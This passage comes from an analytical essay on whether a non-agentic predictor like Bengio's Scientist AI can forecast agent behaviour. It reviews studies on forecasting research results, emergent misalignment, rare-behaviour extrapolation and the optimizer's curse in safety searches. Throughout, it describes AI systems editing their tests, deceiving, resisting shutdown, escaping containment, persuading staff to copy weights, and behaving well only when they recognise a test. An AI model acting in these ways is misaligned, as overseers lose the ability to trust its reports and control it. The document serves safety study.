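The designers must also set the total increase in risk they will accept over a whole deployment. With a stricter limit, less harm is allowed but more predictors count as dangerous, which can weaken the bound in the safety theorem.

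Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an H that withstands optimization pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They reply that H does not have to be perfect for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. This is reasonable for a predictor with no preferences about outcomes, because it has no reason to look for gaps in the definition of H.

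The reply is weaker when developers use the predictor to design agents. Suppose H is the event that an agent copies its own weights to an outside server, and developers keep whichever design has the lowest probability of H. They may end up with an agent that persuades an employee to do the copying. The agent would then escape even if the predictor's estimate for H were exactly right. Developers could also ask about persuasion and many other routes, but they would have to judge when the list covers everything that matters.

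### How well AI systems forecast research results

There is now direct evidence on how well AI can predict the answers to empirical questions, although it comes from language models and not from a system built like the Scientist AI. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell from descriptions of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, which one had done better on a set of benchmarks. The 1,585 test pairs came from conference papers, and each included at least one idea that appeared after the models' training data ended. Off-the-shelf models did no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a paper-search tool was right 77% of the time.

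They also compared this system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs from language research, covering five topics including alignment. The system was right on 64.4% of the pairs and majority votes among the researchers on 48.9%, a difference of only seven pairs. Taking the best researcher on each topic raises the human score to 60%. So the comparison is better evidence that people find the task hard than that the system beats them. On unpublished ideas, which no model could have read about, the system scored 63.6%.

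A year later, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reported 77.1% accuracy with a much smaller model on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, where GPT-5 scored 61.1%. A version trained to explain its choices scored 71.35%. When Wen and colleagues trained their model on its own written reasoning, its accuracy fell to about 48%. The most accurate models in both studies gave a verdict without reasons, which leaves a researcher little to examine.

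Even these questions depend on a human purpose. A model can predict an attack's success rate, but someone has to specify whether a higher rate is better. A high rate is good in a paper that proposes an attack and bad in a paper that proposes a defense. In the data that Wen and colleagues extracted automatically, the most common error was a wrong rule for which result counts as better.

Developers also need to know how large an effect will be. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had language models propose changes to machine-learning programs, ran the changed programs, and asked five leading models to predict the new scores. Over 269 changes, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the effect correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49).

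Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. When the actual change was 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted only about 1.2 on average. But a forecaster with incomplete information should hedge toward the average, so even a calibrated one will underestimate extreme changes. Calibration depends on the average outcome for a given forecast. When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 1 standard deviation, the average gain was about 0.8 (the R² of 0.49 divided by the fitted line's slope of 0.61), so by this measure its forecasts were slightly too extreme.

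No forecaster can be perfect, because results vary between runs of the same experiment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) repeated 24 experiments nine times each to estimate this variation. In forecasts of 1,173 experiment scores, recent models closed about half the gap between the error of a naive rule that repeats the last score and the smallest error that chance variation allows.

Records of past experiments seem to improve a model's predictions more than extra reasoning does. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) found that giving a model records from the same research setting raised the average correlation between its predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort increased it to 0.89. A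 predictor for alignment would therefore benefit from records of many alignment experiments, including failed ones.

Forecasts of failure matter most for safety, but the results are poor. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models the first fifth of each of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. On their scale, repeating the last value scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13. But no method reliably identified the runs that would later fail.

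These studies also supplied a clear measure of success, which alignment research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule from AI systems designing experiments, the systems used their computing power about half as efficiently, though the drop could be due to chance because there were only four tasks. Researchers have begun to apply forecasting to alignment itself, as in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which is about predicting misalignment from training data.

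### Choosing the next experiment

When a predictor is unsure, its probabilities can still help people decide what to test. The usual measure is expected information gain, the amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty on average. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This uncertainty is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when the answer is certain.

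Suppose M has lowered deception on test T, and two explanations are equally likely. Either the agents have become more honest, or they have learned to recognize T and behave well only there. The laboratory could run any of three further experiments.

| Experiment | Chance of low deception if the agents are honest | Chance of low deception if they recognize T | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat T with similar prompts | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
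| Observe the agents in what looks like ordinary work | 90% | 20% | 0.40 bits |
| Run a long study in many workplaces | 99% | 5% | 0.82 bits |

In the second experiment, the overall chance of low deception is 55%, the average of 90% and 20%. That result would raise the probability that the agents are honest from 50% to 82%, and the opposite result would lower it to 11%. The remaining uncertainty would be 0.68 bits in the first case and 0.50 bits in the second, or 0.60 bits on average, so the expected gain is 0.40 bits. The long study would gain twice as much, but if it costs ten times as much, the laboratory should begin with the cheaper one. The predictor only has to supply the percentages in the table, since the scaffold can do the arithmetic and people can run the experiment.

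Jaffe and Sherburn give a related reason to forecast results. A researcher who can predict the outcome of one experiment can save computing power for others whose outcomes are uncertain. But an experiment with an uncertain outcome can still be uninformative. If a test were so noisy that it came out low half the time under both explanations, its outcome would be as uncertain as possible, and the laboratory would learn nothing from it.

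Information gain also doesn't depend on the stakes. If the probability that M teaches agents to hide their deception were 1%, the uncertainty would be only 0.08 bits. An experiment that settled this question would rank far below one that partly resolved a 50/50 question about training speed. Developers who care more about the rare disaster have to weight experiments by their stakes, and choosing those weights is a normative judgment.

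### Learning causes without acting

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system that never acts cannot learn what causes what. To see the difficulty behind this objection, suppose that half of all training runs come from careful laboratories, whose agents deceive 5% of the time, and half from careless ones, whose agents deceive 20% of the time. Careful laboratories use a certain data filter in 80% of their runs and careless ones in 20%, but the filter has no effect.

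A comparison of the runs would show deception in 8% of those with the filter and 17% of those without it. Assigning the filter by coin flip would give 12.5% in both groups, because the filter has no effect. If the data did not show which laboratories were careful, a theory in which the filter halves deception would fit as well as the true theory, and more data of the same sort would not show which was right. The predictor therefore has to distinguish the rate among runs that used the filter from the rate that would follow if someone applied it. Bengio and colleagues mark interventions with the notation do(), from causal inference, and suggest including examples of interventions in training.

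The reply that the predictor's data include other people's experiments is stronger in machine learning than in many fields, because researchers routinely change one setting and measure the result. Wang and colleagues used records of such experiments, and their model predicted better after reading them, without running any experiments itself. Background knowledge also helped. In one case, changing a model's optimizer, the rule that updates its weights, lowered the score by 0.036. The model already used an optimizer of the same family. A simple method that looked up similar past experiments had predicted an improvement of 0.018, while a language model that had read a description of the setup, but no records, predicted a drop of 0.035.

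The LessWrong critic answered a similar reply by saying that such a system only indexes human knowledge and is not a scientist. The critic also expected it to fall behind AI systems that are free to explore. The proposal relies on people to supply new experiments, and *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that new experiments matter. The researchers trained a model to propose improvements to other language models, using a predictor's estimates as the reward. When the predictor had only a fixed set of past results, its rankings of new proposals eventually became worse than random, partly because the model was being optimized against the predictor. The rankings largely held up when the researchers periodically ran the top-rated proposals and added the results to the predictor's data.

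People might not run the right experiments. Bengio and colleagues' argument requires the data to eventually reveal as much about the world's causal structure as observable facts can, and the people who collect the data would have to meet that condition. Some experiments are expensive, and others are too dangerous to run, such as releasing a very capable agent to see whether it resists being switched off. To predict how such an agent would behave, the predictor would have to extrapolate from experiments on weaker agents.

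## Predicting what an agent will want and do before it is trained

A developer choosing between agent designs would want to know how each would behave, preferably before paying to train it and before a dangerous version exists. The third premise of the plan is that the predictor can answer such questions, even about agents more capable than any in its data. How hard they are to answer depends on which aspect of behavior the developer asks about and how much of the agent already exists.

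### What to forecast, and from what

An agent's average behavior on a known test, such as the share of 500 prompts on which it will lie, is the easiest to predict. Errors on single prompts tend to cancel out, and the predictor can often learn from earlier agents' results on the same test.

Rare behavior in deployment is harder. If an agent handles n requests, and p_i is the probability of a serious failure on request i, the chance of at least one failure is

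1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

provided that the failures are independent. If every request had a one-in-a-million chance of failure, a test of 1,000 requests would reveal a failure only 0.1% of the time, while a deployment of a million requests would have a 63% chance of at least one.

The hardest thing to predict about an agent is its learned goal, the goal that best explains how it behaves in situations unlike its training. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), treats such goals as "as-if" descriptions. People can predict much of what a system will do by supposing that it wants whatever earned it reward in training, whether or not it has any experiences. If the predictor correctly identified the goal, it could predict the agent's behavior in situations that no test covers.

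| Starting point | What the predictor can examine | What it still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Architecture, training data, objective and deployment rules | What the training will produce |
| Small trial run | A smaller version of the agent, or the first part of its training | What changes with size or further training |
| Finished weights | The trained agent itself | What the agent will do in situations nobody has tried |

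The plan depends mostly on forecasts from specifications, because developers could not afford to train every candidate design.

### Why training leaves the goal open

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues distinguished two ways an agent can end up with a bad goal. In goal misspecification, the developers state a goal that permits something they did not intend. In goal misgeneralization, the stated goal may be perfect, but the agent learns a different one. The agent then behaves as intended during training and safety testing but not after deployment. This can happen because any finite set of training situations is compatible with many goals.

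Suppose a company trains a coding agent on 10,000 tasks and rewards it whenever its program passes automated checks. The agent cannot alter the checks, and they are thorough enough that only a working program passes. An agent that aims for working programs and one that aims for passed checks would take the same actions on all 10,000 tasks and earn the same reward. After release, some customers give the agent permission to edit the checks. When a program is hard to fix, an agent that aims for working programs keeps trying, while one that aims for passed checks edits the checks.

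Nothing in the training record favors either goal, and another 10,000 tasks of the same kind would not change that. A predictor could still make a justified forecast, because networks learn some goals more easily than others. But it would need evidence from other training runs, or a theory of how networks generalize, to determine which goal this kind of network tends to learn.

Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so one specification can produce different agents depending on the random seed, the number that determines those choices. If 70% of seeds led to an agent that aims for working programs and 30% to one that aims for passed checks, a predictor that could not work out the effect of a particular seed should forecast a 30% chance of check-editing. Its expected Brier score would then be 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7), the lowest it could achieve on this question.

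The average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. Over 1,000 tasks on which the two goals diverge, the expected number of edited checks is 300, but the agent in the example has a 70% chance of editing none and a 30% chance of editing all 1,000.

A developer should also ask why the forecast is 30%. In the original example, the goal depends on the seed, so a retrained copy could turn out differently. The predictor might instead be sure that every seed leads to the same goal and be 30% confident that the goal is passed checks. In that case, testing one trained copy would reveal the goal of every later copy. The developer can tell these cases apart by asking for the probability that two separate runs both produce agents that aim for passed checks. It is 9% if the outcomes are independent across seeds and 30% if they are always the same.

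### A surprise from fine-tuning

The best-known case of unexpected generalization came from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and Betley's group discovered it by accident, according to Li, Dai and colleagues in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

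Other narrow datasets have a similar effect. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that a team at Imperial College London had produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports, and that it occurred more often than with insecure code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers gave three such models 168 prompts from outside their training subjects, eight times each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

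AI safety experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that narrow training would have broad effects, according to Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post about a later paper. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on how well people foresee such effects in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used automated search to find 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but each cause one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. One dataset contained everyday questions and answers with no sign of distress, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

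Twenty-one machine-learning researchers then read examples from 64 of these datasets and guessed what each would cause. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses, which do that well because many of the datasets cause several of the behaviors. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, but this overstates how well it can predict a dataset's effects, because it usually answered resistance to shutdown, which about two-thirds of the datasets increased. In 57% of cases, it picked the exact behavior that the search had targeted, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for random guesses.

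The search favored datasets whose effects AI judges could not guess, so the effects of ordinary data should be easier to predict. But data used in practice can still have surprising effects. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset about business skills had made its deployed model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

Emergent misalignment has the same structure as the coding example. A dataset of bad medical advice is consistent with both a narrow habit of giving bad medical advice and a broad habit of giving harmful answers. Intelligibberish summarizes research in which the broad habit fit the training data better and was more robust to disturbances, so training tends to produce it. Someone who had known this about networks could have predicted emergent misalignment, which gives some reason to expect a predictor with records of many training runs to do better than the surveyed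 experts.

It is less clear how much the outcome depends on chance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task and found no strong runs that fit the data equally well but left the model better aligned in general. However, when Ye and colleagues repeated the training on the datasets they had found, some did not produce the same side effects. Many of the original effects were modest, which may have left more room for chance.

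### Forecasts from a specification

The benchmark in *Alignment Forecasting* is the closest existing test of what the plan requires. A forecaster receives a description of a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster then estimates the probability that the training will increase the failure significantly, by more than harmless training does. The benchmark has over 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures. The researchers reserved some of the datasets and the five strongest models for the final test.

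They used AUROC to measure how well each forecaster ranked cases. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case in which the failure increased than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5, and leading language models that just read the question scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

Splitting the question into parts worked better. An AI auditor read the dataset and rated how coherently it pushed toward the failure in question and how broadly it pushed toward misbehavior in general. A simple formula, fitted to past training runs, combined these two ratings with the failure's usual frequency and the model's failure rate before training. This method scored 0.80, with a Brier score of 0.134 (lower is better). Always answering 22%, the share of test cases in which the failure increased, would give a Brier score of about 0.17. Given the same four numbers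 without the formula, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well (0.785), but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the constant answer. Good calibration therefore seems to require a record of how earlier forecasts of this kind turned out.

The formula relied almost entirely on the breadth rating, which suggests that it is better at recognizing generally harmful data than at predicting which failure will follow. The benchmark also measures failures with multiple-choice questions and covers only training on examples, not reinforcement learning, which Bengio's group considers a main source of unintended goals.

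Other methods look inside the existing model before the new training begins. A network's activations are the numbers its internal units produce as it processes text. Researchers can compare a model's activations when it is instructed to be evil with its activations when it is instructed to be kind. The difference gives a "persona vector", a direction that corresponds to the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes a way to screen training data with these vectors. The method flags a training example if its activations differ greatly from the model's own along that direction, and can catch examples that ordinary content filters miss.

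Li and colleagues based their predictions on distance rather than a trait. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the center of the training data. Prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers after fine-tuning, and the rank correlation with distance averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The method predicts which prompts will draw misbehavior once someone has chosen training data known to cause it. They also reported the layer of each network that gave the best correlation, which they could identify only after training.

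Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast how large an effect training on a dataset would have. They averaged the activations that the dataset produces and added the average to the untrained model's activations while it answered test questions. They used datasets that seemed unrelated to pandas, the UK, Ronald Reagan or New York City but were shaped by other researchers' methods for creating hidden preferences. The results for one open model were as follows:

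| How often the model names it as a favorite | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts were close for the two small changes and far off for the two large ones, and the forecast for New York City was in the wrong direction. The researchers also tried a range of strengths for the added signal and picked the best result, so a developer who did not yet know the outcome might do worse.

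None of these methods identifies a goal, and it is uncertain whether today's fine-tuned models have one that would explain their behavior. If training on bad advice and training on insecure code both gave a model the same evil persona, the same internal direction should underlie both. In one model, Li and colleagues found that the directions for bad medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were not (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. A predictor that explained all these cases by one persona would mispredict some of them.

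### What a small trial can add

A developer can test a dataset by training a smaller model on it first. Ye and colleagues found all their datasets by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and then trained five other models on each dataset. The effect seen in the small model appeared in all five for 72% of the datasets, and in a model eight times as large for 82%. It appeared in all five for 84% of the datasets whose effects AI auditors had guessed, but for only 53% of those whose effects no auditor had guessed. Small trials were therefore less reliable for the effects a developer would be least likely to foresee.

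Another option is to start the full training run and look at its early progress. A predictor can also use the run's specification to anticipate effects that the early results don't show. Zhao and colleagues, whose forecasters could not reliably identify runs that would fail, tested this by training models with code changes that took effect only after the first fifth of the run. Two leading language models read descriptions of the changes and correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs. Assuming that the current leader would stay ahead was right 46% of the time.

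These were forecasts of training curves, which may contain no information about an agent's goals. In the coding example, both agents earn the same reward at every step, so their curves would be identical. A trial could also stop too early to detect misalignment. Three of the six studies of emergent misalignment in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* found that it appeared abruptly during training.

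### Forecasts from finished weights

Once an agent exists, developers can run it, and much of the remaining uncertainty is about what users will ask of it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with earlier OpenAI models, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehavior in these replies to forecast the rate after release. OpenAI reports in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it has started using the method before releases.

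When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. On the types of misbehavior that OpenAI's older tests also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests. Exact rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to reduce.

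Good averages on known tests can mislead, because an agent that can tell tests from real use could do well on every known test and behave differently in real use. When researchers in the same study asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it classified at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real ones.

Simulation is of limited help with rare failures, because a million simulated conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. A language model's replies vary at random, so even a query that has never led to a harmful reply has some probability p of doing so. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated p for each test query and extrapolated from how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases.

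They found that for the riskiest queries, −log p shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a p of 0.1% and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 1%. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 3 to 2, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds. It would then be about 1.33 for 10,000 queries and 0.89 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 5% and 13%.

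The researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a model and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself to other computers. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points for questions where no instructions in the small sample had made the bad choice the more likely answer.

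The method assumes that queries after release come from the same source as the test queries and that risk grows smoothly among them. A back door triggered only by a secret phrase would break the second assumption, because queries without the phrase provide no evidence of it. The coding agent would break the first assumption. If testers always lock the checks, the measured probability of editing them is zero on every test query, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from.

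### Agents more capable than the predictor

Bengio suggests anticipating more capable agents by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do, since larger models with more training are better at finding actions that achieve their goals. Chess suggests that an agent's success may be easier to predict than its actions. Using the standard rating formula, a beginner can forecast that a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. But the beginner can't forecast the player's moves, because anyone who could do that reliably could play equally well by making the same moves.

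A predictor might likewise foresee that a capable agent would avoid being switched off, but not how it would do so. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so this forecast does not require knowing which goal the agent has. The forecast may be enough to decide not to build the agent, but someone designing defenses also needs to know which weakness the agent would exploit. Most other forecasts depend on the goal. In the coding example, a rational agent repairs the program under one goal and edits the checks under the other, so anyone using the method still has to predict which goal training will produce.

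Trends among weaker agents can also be misleading. Suppose that three generations of agents cheat on 12%, 8% and 4% of the tasks in a test. A straight line through these results reaches zero for the fourth generation. But the rate may be falling because each generation is better at recognizing the test, in which case cheating in ordinary work might be rising.

Some evidence suggests that forecasts carry over to stronger models. The best forecaster in *Alignment Forecasting* ranked cases about as well when the researchers held out the five strongest models as when they held out models at random. However, those five were weaker than the AI systems making the forecasts, so the experiment did not test whether a predictor can predict an agent more capable than itself.

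In such a case, the predictor could spend hours on a choice that the agent makes in seconds, and it would have the agent's full specification. If these advantages are not enough, a calibrated predictor should give a middling probability. That could give a developer a reason to wait, but it would not help much in choosing between two designs.

### Whether the predictor has to run the agent

The only known way to find out what some programs do is to run them. Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem implies that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever take a given action. A predictor therefore can't be certain about every possible agent, but it could still give good probabilities about the agents people are likely to build.

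The compute required is a more practical obstacle. To simulate an agent exactly from its specification, the predictor would have to repeat the whole training run and then the agent's reasoning, which would take at least as much compute as building the agent. Exact simulation would also undermine the reason for using a predictor, because a network that reproduced an agent's reasoning step by step would contain a working copy of the agent, whose choices would help determine the predictor's answers.

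Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can model agents without being one. The fine-tuning experiments support the weaker claim that a forecaster can answer coarse questions about the result of training without running it. The auditor in *Alignment Forecasting* sampled only 100 to 200 rows from each 1,000-row dataset. Wang, Xu and colleagues needed about 450 seconds of computing to forecast the effect of the panda data, compared with about 2,500 seconds for the training itself. But their shortcut was least accurate where training changed the model most, and developers most need to foresee those changes.

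Building the agent and testing it in isolation would give more detail, but it would also create the system whose safety is in doubt. Bengio points to incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks.

### Forecasts that change the agent

A developer may change a design after reading a forecast that it would probably produce a deceptive agent. The forecast can still be correct, as long as the question was what would happen if someone trained the agent exactly as originally specified.

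An agent that can read forecasts about itself is harder to predict, because its reaction could make the forecasts wrong, as the drivers' reactions did in the traffic example. Bengio and colleagues propose asking about a hypothetical world in which the predictor has no influence. This avoids the problem, but the answer may not apply to the situation the agent will actually be in. If the agent will work behind a guardrail that uses the predictor, developers need to know how it would behave with the guardrail in place. That includes whether it would look for harmful actions that the guardrail rates as safe, which the predictor can't answer without forecasting its own mistakes.

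Forecasts might also influence agents through training data. If a laboratory publishes many predictions that its next agents will resist shutdown, and those predictions end up in the agents' training data, agents that learn by imitating text could become more likely to resist shutdown.

Having a model forecast its own behavior has not worked well so far. When models in *Alignment Forecasting* predicted the effects of their own fine-tuning, they scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) trained models to predict their own behavior and found that the training also shifted that behavior, so the right answers changed while the models were learning them. A separate predictor avoids this problem because training it doesn't change the agent's weights.

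## Why searching for the safest-looking design misleads

A developer who can easily score designs will want to score many of them and build the one that looks safest. Searching for the highest score favors designs that are safe, but also designs whose safety the predictor overestimates. This is a difficulty for the plan's fourth premise, that the predictor's estimates stay trustworthy under such a search.

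### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the main statistical reason for this problem. When a decision-maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Write μ for an option's true value and V for its estimate. Let c be the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, and b the option that is really best. Then

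V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The left inequality holds because μ_b ≥ μ_c, and the right one because V_c ≥ V_b. The errors do not affect which option is really best, so V_b − μ_b averages zero. The overestimate for the chosen option, V_c − μ_c, therefore averages zero or more.

The overestimate grows with the number of options. If the options are equally good and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the overestimate averages 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten. It is smaller when the options' true values differ. With three options whose true values are 1 apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure after a reader found an error in their simulation.

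Suppose a developer uses the predictor to score 1,000 agent designs for safety. The designs' true safety follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the predictor's errors are independent and follow the same distribution. Variances add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the top-scoring design's estimate averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Safety and error contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, so on average half of that score, about 2.3, is true safety and the rest is error.

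Picking the winner was still the right choice, since no other design had a higher expected safety. A statistics blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), notes that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but does not necessarily make the decision bad. But the developer also has to decide whether to build anything at all. If a design needed a true safety of at least 3 to be worth building, the winner would meet that standard only about one time in six, despite its estimate of 4.6.

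Mistakes that affect every design's score equally do not influence which one wins. If half the variance of the errors came from a mistake shared by all 1,000 designs, selection would inflate the winner's score by 1.3 on average instead of 2.3. The shared mistake could still mislead the developer about whether to build any of them.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. When safety and error are both normal and average safety is zero, the posterior mean is the estimate multiplied by

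variance of true safety / (variance of true safety + variance of error)

In the example, this factor is one half, so the winner's estimate of 4.6 becomes 2.3, which is the winner's average true safety. The correction works as well for the winner as for any other design because it already gives the average true safety of designs with that estimate. Selecting designs by their estimates adds no further information about the errors.

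The correction can change which option ranks first, but only if some options' errors are typically larger than others'. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of coins. One box held 50 coins and was labeled accurately. The other nine held 45 each, and their labels could be wrong by up to about 20. In the commenter's random draw, the highest of those nine labels was 60, so anyone who picked the box with the highest label would have got 45 coins instead of 50.

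The Scientist AI's training target is a Bayesian posterior, and an exact posterior mean is not subject to the optimizer's curse, but only if the prior over the designs that the search produces and the model of the errors are both correct. Suppose the search produces designs with an average safety of −2, but the correction assumes an average of 0. The selected design's corrected score would average 1.3, but its true safety would average only 0.3. If the assumed average is correct but the errors have a standard deviation of 2 and the developer assumes 1, the corrected score would average 3.6 and the true safety 1.4.

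Ben-Haim asks where a decision-maker is supposed to get these distributions, and a commenter on the LessWrong post raised the same doubt about the prior. For agents, records of earlier designs are a starting point. But a search may concentrate on designs unlike any in the records, so a predictor that is well calibrated on the agents people have built could be badly calibrated on the ones the search finds.

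A pass/fail check has the same weakness. Suppose a check passes 1% of dangerous designs and 90% of safe ones.

| Candidates that are dangerous | Candidates that pass | Passing designs that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 0.12% |
| 90% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| 99.9% | 1.1% | 92% |

The check is equally accurate in every row. A developer who tests it on familiar designs, most of them safe, could conclude that almost nothing dangerous passes. If a search for more capable agents then moves to a set of designs where only one in a thousand is safe, most of the designs that pass will be dangerous.

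If the check wrongly passes 1% of dangerous designs and the overall pass rate falls close to 1%, the developer has reason to suspect that most passes are mistakes. The pass rate is no longer a reliable warning if the program that generates the designs learns from past verdicts, because it may then propose dangerous designs that pass far more than 1% of the time.

### Rare blunders and unfamiliar designs

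The optimizer's curse is one case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: random error (the optimizer's curse), movement outside the range of past data, mistakes about cause and effect, and manipulation by another agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says random error seems the easiest of the four to beat, because Bayes' rule is enough. The other three make it harder to get the prior and the error model right.

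A search for the safest design can go wrong outside the range of past data. Suppose an agent's safety is x − 0.05x², where x measures some design feature. All earlier agents had an x between 0 and 2, where this curve is nearly a straight line, so a predictor might learn that safety equals x. A search would then choose the largest x available. If that were x = 20, the predicted safety would be 20 and the true safety 0, while the best design, at x = 10, would have a safety of 5. A good Bayesian predictor would also give weight to curved relationships, so its prediction at x = 20 would be very uncertain. Whether this would be true of a trained network is an empirical question.

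Mistakes about causes arise when a feature accompanies safety without producing it. If careful laboratories write long safety reports, a predictor may rate designs with long reports as safer, and a search could then raise a design's score just by lengthening its report. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a model that scores chatbot answers learns to favor long ones. If the Scientist AI's training on interventions works, developers can partly guard against this by asking it what would happen if someone lengthened the report and changed nothing else.

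Even errors that are independent of safety can ruin a search if very large ones are common enough. A distribution has a heavy tail if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a search that keeps only options scoring above a threshold, assuming that error is independent of true value. It proves that if the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold raises the expected true value of the kept options without limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the expected true value falls back to the average of all options as the threshold rises, so an extreme search does no better than a random pick.

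A similar effect occurs if we change the earlier example slightly, so that the predictor mistakenly adds 10 to its estimate for one design in 1,000.

| Designs scored | Winner's average true safety, ordinary errors only | With rare blunders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

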